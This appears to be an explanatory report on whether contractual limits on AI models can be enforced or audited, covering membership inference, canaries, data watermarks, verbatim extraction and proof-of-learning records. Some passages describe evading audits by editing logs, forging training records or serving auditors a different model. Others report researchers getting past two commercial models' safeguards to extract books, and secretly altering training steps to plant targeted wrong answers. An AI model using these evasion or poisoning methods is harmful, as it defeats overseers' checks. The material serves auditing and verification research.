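# Can contractual restrictions on AI models be technically enforced or audited?

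## What AI contracts promise, and what it means to check a promise

Contracts for artificial intelligence (AI) models contain promises about things that the other party cannot see. For example, a chatbot provider may promise in writing not to train on the documents a company sends it. But training takes place in data centres that the customer will never enter, and it produces a file of numbers in which nobody can simply look up a document. Promises to delete data, keep a model away from certain uses, keep its behaviour stable, or keep its training below a certain size are similarly hard to check. All of these promises are easy to write, but whether anyone can tell if they were kept depends on what evidence training and use leave behind, and on who holds it.

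In this report, the developer is the party that trains the model and makes the promise about its training. The auditor is whoever checks that promise, whether a customer, a data owner, a hired firm, a regulator or a court's expert.

### Five kinds of promise

The most common promise is that certain data will stay out of training. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern business use of its Claude models, state: "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." Customer Content covers both what the customer sends and what the model returns. However, Anthropic may use any feedback that customers choose to give, and under its *Service Specific Terms*, a customer who switches on "Development Partner Mode" allows training on the data it submits. Finding a customer's text in a model therefore doesn't prove a breach. Somebody at the customer may have changed the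 setting, or the developer may have obtained the same text from a public web page. The contract restricts training on text obtained through the services, but most tests can detect only that a model was trained on the text, not how the developer obtained it.

A deletion promise goes further, because it concerns data that the other party already holds. Under the same Anthropic terms, each party must destroy the other's confidential information on request, except for backups and copies that the law requires it to keep. Destroying the files doesn't deal with a model that somebody has already trained on them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which controls access to large collections of human genetic data, addresses such models in *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025). Under this policy, a generative model that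 approved researchers develop with the data counts as a derivative of the data. They may share the model only with other approved users, and they may not keep it when the project closes. A less strict alternative is machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if the developer had never used certain data. Showing that the change worked is a hard technical problem, which the NIH policy avoids.

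With use restrictions, it is often the customer who makes the promise and the vendor, the company that sells access to the model, who wants to check it. Anthropic's customers may not use its services to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models". The model's answers leave the vendor's servers as ordinary text, and whatever the customer does with that text happens outside the vendor's systems. Some of the terms are also hard to test. An engineer may be able to establish that a customer trained a model on Claude's answers, but not whether the model "competes". Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the word "intentionally" in the surveillance clause of OpenAI's 2026 Pentagon agreement raises a similar problem, because compliance may come to depend on how somebody characterises the use.

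In a stability promise, a vendor commits to a model staying the same or behaving as described. In 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, adopted a contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, for purchases in which a large language model handles government data. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that the agency issued it for immediate use, ahead of formal rulemaking. The clause lets the vendor change the model. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, described it as combining notice of a change with access to the successor model and tests that the buyer runs. Zava recommends the same structure to private buyers, arguing that a contractual right should connect to something the buyer can test. Ordinary commercial terms can offer much less. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and disclaims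 any warranty that the outputs are accurate, so the contract gives a customer little to compare a test result with.

The rarest promise is a limit on computation. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, reported that an earlier contract with OpenAI had capped how large a model Microsoft could train. They gave the unit as calculations per second, but a cap on training has to limit the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (counted in FLOP), because slow chips can reach any total if they run long enough. In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced a revised agreement. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as a person at most mental tasks) before OpenAI declared that AGI existed, then "the models will be subject to compute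 thresholds". OpenAI published the same wording. Microsoft gave no number and said only that the thresholds were well above the size of the systems behind the leading models of the day, so no outsider could have checked this promise, even if they could measure the computation exactly. The thresholds may no longer apply. Microsoft (2026) left them out of its summary of an April 2026 amendment, and Willison (2026) read one phrase in that summary as the end of the contract's AGI clause, to which the thresholds had been tied.

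### Enforcing, auditing and attesting

Enforcing an AI contract means that a technical measure prevents a breach, as a speed limiter stops a lorry driver from going too fast. Auditing means that somebody finds the breach afterwards, as a roadside camera catches a driver who has already broken the limit. Attesting means that the party under the obligation produces proof of compliance while the work goes on. A tachograph does this for a haulier: it is a sealed instrument in the cab that records the speed continuously, so the haulier can prove afterwards that the driver kept to the limit throughout.

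A customer could enforce a no-training promise by running the model on its own machines, so that its documents never reach the developer. It could audit the promise by testing the developer's next model for traces of the documents. Attesting to the promise would require the developer's computers to issue a signed statement during training that lists exactly which data went in.

Contracts on their own mostly lead to auditing. Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law, notes that a contractor in dispute with a US agency typically has to keep performing and seek relief later, usually in money, whereas a technical control can stop the conduct when it matters. A finding after the event is also only as useful as the remedy available. Anthropic's terms, for example, limit each party's liability, except for indemnities, to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months.

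Lawyers and engineers use the word "attestation" for different things. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that federal contractors must report a material violation of the new clause within 72 hours and must demonstrate compliance through measures that include subcontractor attestations and documented due diligence. Those attestations are statements that people sign. In computer security, an attestation is a statement signed by hardware or software about which code ran on which inputs. To fake one, someone must break the machine's security or steal its signing key, which is possible but harder than signing a false form.

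How much this matters depends on whether the developer is careless or dishonest. A careless developer breaks promises by accident, for example, when a web crawler ignores an exclusion list or an engineer loads an old copy of a dataset that still includes a client's files that were meant to be removed. The developer's logs are accurate, so an auditor who reads them will find the mistake. A dishonest developer knows what the auditor will look at and can edit the logs, reword the forbidden documents before training so that tests for the original wording fail, or show the auditor one model and serve customers another. The GSA clause's 72-hour rule and paperwork work well against carelessness. When the developer is dishonest, they mainly add a false statement to the original breach, which may help a prosecutor but does not help anyone detect the breach. Many technical checks are limited in the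 same way because they rely on evidence the developer supplies.

### How training works, and what an auditor can see

A language model is a very large formula whose output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. To train it, the developer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and feeds them through the model in batches. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so worse predictions have a higher loss. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. The training program calculates which way to change each weight to lower the average loss on the batch, changes each one slightly, and moves on to the next batch. During a long run, it also saves copies of the weights, called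 checkpoints, so the developer can restart from one after a fault.

Training on a text therefore tends to lower the model's loss on that text, and many tests look for this trace. But all the batches adjust the same weights, so no weight belongs to a single document. As a result, the trace of any one document is usually faint, and nobody can remove a document by deleting specific weights.

What an auditor can learn depends on the level of access:

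- **Outputs.** With black-box access the auditor can send the model inputs and read its outputs, and nothing more. Some services return probabilities along with the text, which lets the auditor calculate a loss. Others return text alone.
- **Weights.** With the file itself the auditor can calculate the exact loss on any text and can compare the file with an earlier copy. The file contains no list of the data that went into it.
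- **Records.** A training record is the saved sequence of checkpoints, data batches and settings. An auditor who has it can repeat selected training steps and see whether they lead from one checkpoint to the next.
- **Hardware.** Access to the machines, or to trustworthy measurements from them, can show how much computation took place, including computation that appears in no record.

Deeper access does not always reveal everything that shallower access does. A court's expert with the complete training record may not know which model is answering customers today, while a customer with only black-box access can at least notice that the answers have changed. Deeper access is also riskier for the developer, because it exposes the weights, data and methods that its business depends on keeping secret.

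### Tests and false accusations

A teacher suspects that a pupil saw the answer key before an exam with ten questions and four options for each. The pupil got all ten right. A pupil who guessed blindly would do that about once in a million exams (4<sup>10</sup> is 1,048,576), but one who had studied would do it quite often. The one-in-a-million figure therefore doesn't show that the pupil cheated, because it assumes that an innocent pupil would have guessed.

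Suppose instead that the exam had included five nonsense questions whose "correct" answers the teacher had picked at random. Studying wouldn't help with these, and even a clever innocent pupil would have only a 1 in 4<sup>5</sup>, or 1 in 1,024, chance of matching all five.

An audit of this kind is a hypothesis test. The auditor states a null hypothesis, which is the innocent explanation, chooses something to measure, and decides in advance which results would lead to an accusation. The false positive rate is the probability of such a result when the null hypothesis is true. When the question is whether a developer trained on certain data, it is the probability that the auditor accuses a developer who did not.

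Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, made the innocent explanation precise. Imagine that a developer has collected a dataset that includes the disputed item *x*, and then flips a coin to decide whether to remove *x* before training a model *f*. The null hypothesis is that the coin led to removal. If *T*(*f*, *x*) is the measurement, for example the loss on *x*, and *S* is the set of results that count as an accusation, then

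false positive rate = Pr[ *T*(*f*, *x*) ∈ *S* | the developer trained *f* without *x* ].

To calculate this, the auditor has to know how models trained without *x* behave on *x*. A laboratory can find out by training a few hundred small models. An outsider auditing a commercial model doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and could not afford to repeat the training anyway. A low loss may therefore mean that the developer used the article, or only that the article is easy to predict.

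Zhang and colleagues propose a solution that works like the nonsense questions. A news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article before posting it. If a developer did not train on the article, the chance that its model would assign the true number a higher probability than every other possible number is at most one in a billion. Establishing this requires no retraining. The calculation holds only if the publisher drew the number at random and the draw did not influence the model except through training on the article.

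Even at a false positive rate of 1 percent, a publisher that tests 1,000 articles against a model that used none of them should expect to make about ten false accusations.

### Why "never" is harder to prove than "once"

A positive test result can be much stronger evidence than a negative one. Suppose a test has a false positive rate of 1 percent and catches 30 percent of real uses, and the auditor initially considers use and non-use equally likely. A positive result raises the probability of use from 50 to about 97 percent, while a negative result lowers it only to about 41 percent. A better test narrows this gap. Still, one clear trace can establish that use occurred, whereas a failed search may mean only that the trace was too faint or that the auditor looked in the wrong place.

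Most promises in AI contracts are negative: no training on certain files, no surviving copy of a particular model, no training run above a set size. To prove one of them, someone has to turn it into a positive statement about a complete set. For example, "we never used your files" becomes "here is everything we used, this produced the model, and there was no other training". The last claim is the hardest to prove, because a developer can show an auditor a flawless record of one training run without disclosing another run in a different building.

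There are five views on where proof of compliance should come from. The first is that the finished model is enough, because good tests can reveal what went into it. The second is that training must leave a record that others can check. Since a record may omit things, some researchers want to account for the computing hardware, so that no large training run goes unseen. A fourth view, which concerns restrictions on use, is that the vendor should control where the model runs so that it can block forbidden requests. Finally, many lawyers expect enforcement to come mostly from legal duties and penalties, with court orders giving access to files that no outside test can reach.

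They disagree on four questions. Can tests keep false accusations rare when nobody added a random mark to the data beforehand? Can anyone verify that a developer has removed data from a trained model? Can a false or incomplete training record pass inspection? And are customers using the same model the auditor tested, and does it behave the same way for them as for the auditor?

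## The view that a finished model can be tested for the data it was trained on

The main argument for testing the finished model is that a data owner can do it without the developer's permission and without trusting anything the developer says. A developer that breaks a promise about training data usually holds most of the evidence (data files, logs and machines) and can keep outsiders away from it. But it earns money by letting people use the model, and anyone who uses the model can look for traces of the data in its answers. The developer also can't know in advance which documents the owner will check.

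The results can also be very strong, especially when the owner has hidden a random number in the document. Courts have looked for evidence in models' outputs too. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, note that in two US copyright cases over AI training, the judges remarked that the plaintiffs had brought no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their works. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German court ruled that both the reproduced text and the memorised copy inside the model can infringe copyright, although that ruling was under appeal when the paper was written.

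Most data owners have hidden nothing in their documents. They have to start from the loss.

### Testing one document

The simplest form of membership inference uses a single measurement, the suspect model's loss on the disputed item. Training on an item tends to lower the model's loss on it, so the auditor accuses the developer of training on the item if the loss is below some threshold.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, showed that a loss threshold can fail badly. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 small photographs and kept another 25,000 aside. On an even mix of the two groups, the loss threshold gave the right answer about 60 percent of the time. The test should be most reliable for the photographs with the lowest losses, but only 48 percent of the lowest 1 percent were in the training set, slightly worse than chance.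 With the threshold set to allow a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the test identified none of the training photographs.

This happens because some items are easy. A clear picture of a ship has a low loss whether or not the model was trained on it. Most of the 60 percent came from photographs with high losses, and all of those with the very highest losses were ones the model had not been trained on. A developer could cite a very high loss in its defence, at least for a small classifier like this one. A language model is typically trained on a text only once, which may barely lower its loss on that text, so a high loss is much weaker evidence that the text was not used.

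Average accuracy hides these differences. Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary tests. One identifies 0.1 percent of people with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, while the other is right 50.05 percent of the time about everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first could support an accusation. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend judging a test by how many actual uses of training data it detects at a very low false positive rate.

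A better test allows for how easy each item is. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, explain that early tests applied one threshold to everything and that setting it separately for each item improves them greatly. The best-known way to do this is the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced. Researchers call it an attack because they study membership inference as a threat to privacy: learning that a person's record was in a medical dataset may reveal that the person was ill. An auditor would use it as follows:

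1. Collect data that resembles the suspect model's training data.
2. Train many reference models, each on a different random half of it, so that any given item ends up in about half of the models.
3. Calculate every reference model's loss on the disputed item *x*. Fit one bell curve to the losses of the models trained with *x* and another to the losses of those trained without it.
4. Calculate the suspect model's loss on *x* and compare the heights of the two curves at that point.

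If ℓ is the suspect model's loss, the comparison is a ratio:

Λ = *p*(ℓ | trained with *x*) / *p*(ℓ | trained without *x*).

The auditor accuses the developer if Λ is large enough. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, for any chosen false positive rate, no test catches more real uses than one that sets a threshold on the likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates this test. It compares losses instead of whole models, and it assumes that the losses follow bell curves, so the auditor only has to estimate four numbers, a mean and a spread for each of the two curves.

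Suppose reference models trained without a certain article have an average loss of 3.0 on it, those trained with it average 2.7, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1. The suspect model's loss is 2.72, which is 0.2 standard deviations from the average for models trained with the article and 2.8 from the average for models trained without it, so Λ is about 49. For an easier article, on which models average 2.7 without having been trained on it, the same loss would not be evidence of training.

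The second step takes the most computation. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) describes a typical set-up for small images, with 256 reference models, 128 trained with the item and 128 without. A less demanding version, which *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) also describes, uses only models trained without the item and estimates how often such a model would have a loss as low as the suspect model's. In the example above, that would happen about 0.26 percent of the time. This version gives a weaker signal because it doesn't account for how a model trained on the item would behave.

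Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA correctly identified about ten times as many training examples as earlier methods at low false positive rates on their image classifier. Researchers still treat it as the benchmark for tests with reference models, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026). But nobody outside a large developer can train hundreds of copies of a commercial language model. Tests of single passages also often do little better than guessing on language models.

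### Testing a whole collection

A publisher or a corporate customer usually wants to know whether the developer used its archive, not just one paragraph, and weak evidence from many documents can add up. Suppose that training shifts a document's score by only a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too little to detect in one document. If an auditor compares 1,000 used documents with 1,000 similar unused ones, the difference between the averages is about 2.2 times its standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in the expected direction only about once in 80 attempts.

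Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, built a test on this principle. An author gives a neutral arbiter two sets of text: published work that the developer may have used, and unpublished work of the same kind, such as rejected drafts of the same chapters. The arbiter splits each set in half and calculates 52 scores for every text in the first halves. Some scores are versions of the loss. Others are based only on the least predictable words, compare the loss before and after adding typing errors, or divide the loss by the text's size after ordinary file compression. No single score works on every kind of writing, so the arbiter fits a linear formula that weights the scores by how well they separate published from unpublished text.

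It then applies the formula to the second halves and compares the averages. The result is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the developer did not use the published texts. Holding back the second halves matters because a formula with 52 inputs will always produce some difference on the data used to fit it.

Maini and colleagues tried this on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data is public, using twenty parts of that data, from patents to film subtitles. When they compared 1,000 training texts with 1,000 unused texts, the p-value was 0.01 or lower for every part. When they compared two sets of unused text, no p-value fell below 0.58, but this check was less demanding because each set had only 500 texts. They had also tried other ways of cleaning up the scores, some of which raised false alarms on two of the twenty parts.

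An author can use this method only with unpublished material that they have kept private. The arbiter also needs access to the model's loss. Many commercial services don't reveal it, so Maini and colleagues suggest that a body such as a law enforcement agency act as arbiter. Zhang and colleagues object to comparing published text with unpublished text, because a finished chapter differs from a rejected draft in ways other than whether the model has read it.

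A positive result for an archive does not show which of its documents the developer used. That can matter under a contract if, say, a licence covered half of them. Niu, Ge and Huang's *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (November 2026) handles single documents, whole collections and lists of suspicious documents within one system.

The method first splits each document into passages, because a model may have retained only a few memorable paragraphs of a long report. Each passage gets a p-value, *p*, from a comparison with passages that the developer is known not to have used. The document's score is the average of cot(π*p*) over its passages. This function is zero at *p* = 0.5 but about 318 at *p* = 0.001. A document with seven passages at 0.5 and one at 0.001 therefore scores about 40 and stands out, whereas the plain average of its p-values, 0.44,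 would look ordinary.

The auditor ranks the document against *n* other documents that the developer did not use. If *b* of them score at least as high, the document's p-value is (1 + *b*)/(*n* + 1). With 99 comparison documents, the p-value cannot be lower than 1 in 100.

To test a whole collection, the auditor measures the gap between its scores and those of the comparison documents, then repeatedly shuffles the two groups together and counts how often a random split produces a gap at least as large. To identify individual documents, the auditor uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of listed documents that the model was not trained on. With *m* documents and a limit of *q*, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position *r* at which the p-value is no greater than *rq*/*m*, and lists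 the first *r* documents. In a collection of 100 with a limit of 10 percent, a list of ten requires the tenth-smallest p-value to be 0.01 or less.

All of this assumes that the unused documents in the collection resemble the comparison documents so closely that nobody could tell from the scores which group they came from. Niu and colleagues prove that small departures from this assumption increase the error rates by a correspondingly small amount. They also tested a larger departure by filling the comparison set with medical records that had unusually long answers. The share of false entries then rose above the 10 percent limit in collections where the developer had used few of the records.

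Their results differ sharply between pre-training, when developers first train a model on an enormous general collection, and fine-tuning, when they train it further on a smaller, selected one. The system could nearly always detect that a developer had used half of a collection of 100 scientific papers to pre-train a Pythia model, but it could identify fewer than one in ten of the papers involved. It identified about three quarters of the medical records in the fine-tuning data of a small Llama model. An auditor needs more than an ordinary account with the service, because the method requires the probability the model assigns to each word and a few documents that the auditor already knows were or were not used in training. For fine-tuning, it also requires access to the model as it was before that stage.

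### Canaries

The tests so far all depend on finding text that shows how a model would behave if it had not been trained on the data. A data owner can avoid this problem by planting a canary, a random string, in the data. The owner draws the canary from a large set of equally likely strings, and the strings not drawn provide the comparison.

Let *X* be the set of possible strings and |*X*| the number of strings in it. The publisher draws one string, *x*, with equal probability for each, and puts it in a document. Later, the auditor calculates the suspect model's loss on every string in *X*, sorts them from the lowest loss upwards, and accuses the developer if *x* is among the first *k*. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the developer did not train on *x*, and the draw had no other influence on the model, then

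false positive rate ≤ *k*/|*X*|.

The proof is short. Take any model that owes nothing to the draw. Its losses put the strings in a fixed order, and at most *k* of them can occupy the first *k* places. The publisher's draw picks each string with probability 1/|*X*|, so the chance that it picked one of those is at most *k*/|*X*|. This holds for every such model, so it also holds on average over all the models that the developer's training might have produced. ∎

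With a random nine-digit number, |*X*| is 1,000,000,000. If the auditor accuses the developer whenever the number the publisher drew ranks in the top 1,000, the chance of a false accusation is at most 1,000/1,000,000,000, or one in a million. A model that was not trained on the data may still have an oddly low loss on a particular number, but the bound already includes the chance that the publisher drew that number.

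Sorting a billion numbers by loss takes a lot of computation, so the auditor can compare the true number with a random sample of alternatives instead. A model that was not trained on the true number again has a one in a million chance of giving it a lower loss than 999,999 others drawn in the same way. If a service returns only text, the auditor can prompt the model with the words that come before the number and check whether it produces the number. With ten guesses, a model that was not trained on the number has at most a ten in a billion chance of producing it.

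A publisher can combine evidence from many canaries, even if a model has memorized each one only faintly. For example, the publisher could put a different random number in each of 1,000 articles and count how many rank in the top 1 percent of their alternatives. A model that wasn't trained on the articles should produce about ten. Because the publisher drew the numbers independently, 25 or more would occur by chance less than once in ten thousand attempts, so a count that high would be evidence of training even if no single article was convincing.

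Unlike most tests, canaries can also show how a developer obtained a text. A company could put one number in the copy of a report that it sends to a chatbot provider and a different number in the copy on its website. If a test indicates that the provider's next model was trained on the first number, and the company used that number nowhere else, the provider probably obtained the report through the chatbot. The company would still have to check that no employee had turned on a setting that permitted training.

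The owner must do all this before sharing the document. The owner must draw the string at random and be able to prove later that it chose the string before seeing the model, for example by leaving a sealed list with a notary. The string should also be meaningless, because a model can learn it from other pages if people start quoting it. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding it in a part of a web page's code that readers never see. However, a developer's software for cleaning web pages may routinely strip out such code, and a dishonest developer can search for it.

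Longer and more natural strings are harder to filter out. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) generated fake passages of varying length, from smooth prose to near-gibberish. Zhang and colleagues point out that this work did not rank the planted text against random alternatives, so it lacks the *k*/|*X*| guarantee. An owner could add the guarantee by generating a large batch of such passages and choosing one at random to plant.

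### Data watermarks

A data watermark spreads a secret statistical pattern over a whole dataset, whereas a canary sits in one place, where a developer can delete it. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the owner rewrites the text to contain slightly more green words than chance would produce. A model trained on the text tends to overuse green words too. Zhang and colleagues accept this as sound evidence because the owner drew the key at random, so a model that wasn't trained on the text should not favour green words. They accept canaries for the same reason.

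*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) uses pairs of words instead. The secret key is 250 pairs drawn at random from the words ranked between 50th and 500th by frequency in the dataset. A language model then edits the dataset so that the words in each pair appear together more often. Where a text contains only one word of a pair, the model adds the other if it fits naturally and removes the first if it doesn't. After three rounds, for example, "Which best describes what keeps the Moon orbiting around Earth?" became "Which is found by scientists to best describe what keeps the Moon circling Earth?" The edited text can be a little clumsy, but another language model judged that the meaning was the same in 93 to 96 percent of cases.

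To test a suspect model, they ask it 20,000 times to write a question and record which words appear together in the outputs. For each possible pair of words, they calculate how much more strongly the two are correlated in the outputs than in the original, unedited dataset, and they flag the pair if the increase exceeds a threshold. If the developer never used the edited dataset, the secret pairs are a random selection from all possible pairs, so the test should flag about the same share of them as of all pairs. For example, if the test flags 10 percent of all pairs, it should flag about 25 of the 250 secret pairs for a model that wasn't trained on the edited dataset, and it would flag 40 or more around 0.2 percent of the time.

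Statisticians call this a randomisation test. Its false positive rate depends only on the random draw of the key, so it holds for any model and training method. Huang and colleagues tested two unmarked models with 1,000 random keys each, and the false positive rate generally stayed at or below the intended level.

The researchers fine-tuned four open models, with between two and nine billion weights, on edited versions of three sets of exam questions, and repeated each combination with five different keys. At the 5 percent level, their test detected the watermark in 58 of the 60 runs. Two rival methods, which also need only the model's text, detected their own watermarks in 36 and 10 runs. Chance would produce about three detections in 60 runs, so even the weakest method did better than chance.

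The method that scored 36, TRACE, did far better in its inventors' own tests. In *Leave No Trace*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewrite a dataset with a text watermark from Google DeepMind, then examine the model's answers at the points where several next words were about equally plausible, because the watermark can affect the choice most there. Across four datasets and three models, they reported p-values from 0.05 down to 2 × 10<sup>−172</sup>. Part of the gap may come from the test material, since TRACE gave a weaker signal on multiple-choice questions, which Huang and colleagues used. In both cases, though, the people comparing the methods had designed one of them.

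Nearly all of this evidence comes from fine-tuning, where a model is trained on a small dataset several times over. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 1,000 edited questions, going through the set three times. When they mixed in other text so that the questions made up 3.3 percent of the total, the median result was still significant at the 5 percent level for all four models. At 0.7 percent, it was significant only for the two largest. A company's documents would make up a far smaller share of a commercial model's pre-training data, and Huang and colleagues did not test their method at that scale.

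The owner also has to edit the data before anyone else receives it, so the method can't be used on data already released. Many companies would not want a machine to reword their contracts or medical records. Random deletions and swapped synonyms weakened the signal but usually didn't destroy it. However, Huang and colleagues don't claim that a watermark can survive if a developer rewrites the whole dataset to remove it.

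### Verbatim extraction

In extraction, the auditor gives the model the beginning of a text and the model produces the rest. This needs no preparation, and a judge can understand the result without any statistics. Zhang and colleagues accept it as proof too, and justify this with a rough version of the canary bound. Let *P* be the set of prompts that the auditor tries and *U* the set of plausible continuations. If all the continuations were about equally likely beforehand, a model that never saw the text would have a chance of at most about |*P*|/|*U*| of producing the right one.

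This probability is tiny for a long passage. Even if an author had only two reasonable choices for each word, a passage of 100 words would have 2<sup>100</sup> versions, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. The calculation fails when there is only one way to continue, as with a list of consecutive numbers, or when the prompt already contains the answer. The equal-likelihood assumption is never exactly true, but for a long passage of original prose it can be wrong by an enormous factor without changing the conclusion.

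Ahmed and colleagues applied the idea to four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue exactly, and then kept asking for more. Two of the models complied at once, while the researchers had to get past the safeguards of the other two. To avoid counting coincidences, they ignored any match shorter than about 100 words. These are their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

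| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact passage (words) | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them by how much they memorised. GPT-4.1, for instance, refused to continue after the first chapter, which doesn't show whether the rest of the book is in its weights. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training data ended. None of the models could continue even its opening.

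Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of four books, two of them still in copyright, but in most of the experiments on copyrighted books the researchers recovered 10 percent or less. They had mostly chosen books that an earlier study had found to be heavily memorised by another model. Models memorise repeated text most easily, and famous books appear on the internet in many copies and quotations. A confidential report that a customer sent to a chatbot once lacks that repetition. If a model can reproduce the report, the customer has excellent evidence that the developer trained on it, but a developer could train on thousands of such reports without the model being able to reproduce any of them.

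## The view that training must leave a record that others can check

An auditor testing a finished model can look only for documents they already have in mind. A customer can test for its own files, but nobody can reconstruct a full list of the training data from the weights, because different datasets can produce nearly the same weights. Supporters of training records therefore want the developer to keep a history of the training run and let somebody check it. Accountants similarly compare some of the entries in a company's ledger with receipts, because the bank balance doesn't show what the company spent its money on.

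Once an auditor has confirmed that the documents in the record produced the weights, a customer can search the record for its own files.

Ordinary quality tests can also miss deliberate changes to training. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) chose ten inputs for an image classifier and ten for a language model. For each input, they secretly altered 100 of the 10,000 training steps to make the model give a particular wrong answer. This worked every time, but the classifier's overall accuracy fell only from 93.14 to 93.06 percent, and the language model's accuracy at predicting the next token changed by about 0.02 percentage points.

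### Proof of learning

A training step is a calculation that someone else can repeat. In its simplest form it is

*w*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *w*<sub>*t*</sub> − *η* *g*<sub>*t*</sub>,

where *w*<sub>*t*</sub> is the list of weights before step *t* and *η* is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. The gradient, *g*<sub>*t*</sub>, gives the rate at which the average loss on the batch rises as each weight increases. Anyone who has the old weights, the batch and the settings can calculate the new weights.

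Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, used this to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief may have the final weights, but only the party that trained the model has the checkpoints from along the way. The same record can serve as evidence of how the training was done:

1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint every *k* steps, together with the order of the batches, the learning rate and the other settings.
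2. The auditor loads one of the checkpoints and repeats the training up to the next one.
3. The auditor measures the distance between the weights it calculated, *w*′, and the weights in the record, *w*. It accepts this part of the record if ‖*w*′ − *w*‖ ≤ *δ*.

The tolerance, *δ*, is necessary because even an honest repeat of the training rarely gives exactly the same numbers. Jia and colleagues set it at about a hundredth of the average distance between two models trained separately on the same data with the same settings.

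Repeating every step would take as much computation as the original training. Jia and colleagues found that checking only the one or two steps in each pass through the data where the weights changed most was enough to catch the forgeries they tried. Genuine steps tend to be small, whereas a forger may need a large jump to connect one set of weights to another. However, a forger who knows this rule can avoid large jumps, and other researchers later produced false records that passed the test.

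### How many steps an auditor has to repeat

An auditor can make its choices unpredictable by picking steps at random. If a share *f* of the steps in a record is false and the auditor repeats *n* random steps, then

probability of finding at least one false step = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 1 percent of the steps are false and the auditor repeats 300 steps chosen at random, the probability that all 300 are genuine is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 0.049. The auditor therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false step. This chance hardly depends on the length of the run, so the same 300 steps would suffice for a run of a million steps, where they are only 0.03 percent of the work. In general, if a fraction *f* of the steps is false, an auditor needs to repeat about 3/*f* steps to have a 95 percent chance of finding a false one.

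This works well against a developer that invented a large part of its record, but a breach of contract may involve far fewer steps. In a run of 18,000 steps with about 490,000 tokens per batch, a customer's archive of five million tokens would fill about ten batches. If the developer trained on the archive in ten steps and recorded other text in its place, 300 random checks would have only about a 15 percent chance of including one of those steps. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the auditor would have to repeat about a quarter of the run. The developer could also spread the archive across thousands of batches. More steps would then be false, but each would differ only slightly from the recorded version, perhaps by less than the tolerance.

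The calculation also assumes that the developer can't change the record after learning which steps the auditor has picked. The developer therefore has to publish a commitment to the record first. It runs each checkpoint through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string and gives a different string if even one bit of the file changes. It then joins the strings in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one string is left, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. The last string commits the developer to the whole record, and the developer can later show that a particular checkpoint is part of that record without revealing the others.

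### Proof of training data

Proof of learning was meant to show that someone had done the work of training a model. A customer wants to know which data the developer used. This is harder to establish because a forger may be able to construct a second training history that shows only permitted data and ends in the same weights. For example, the forger can start the false history very close to the final weights, or design batches whose gradients point towards them.

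Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, make this difficult by taking some choices away from the developer. Training begins from random weights and usually goes through the data in a random order. A computer produces both from a seed, a number that anyone can use to reproduce the same "random" sequence. In their scheme, the developer has to calculate the seed from the data before training begins:

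*s* = *H*( *H*(*d*<sub>1</sub>) ∘ *H*(*d*<sub>2</sub>) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*<sub>*a*</sub>) ∘ *r* ).

Here *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>*a*</sub> are the documents, *H* is a hash function, and ∘ means joining strings end to end. The developer chooses *r*, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. If the developer later replaces a forbidden document with a harmless one, the seed changes, which also changes the starting weights and the order of all the other documents. The saved checkpoints will no longer match the order that the new list requires.

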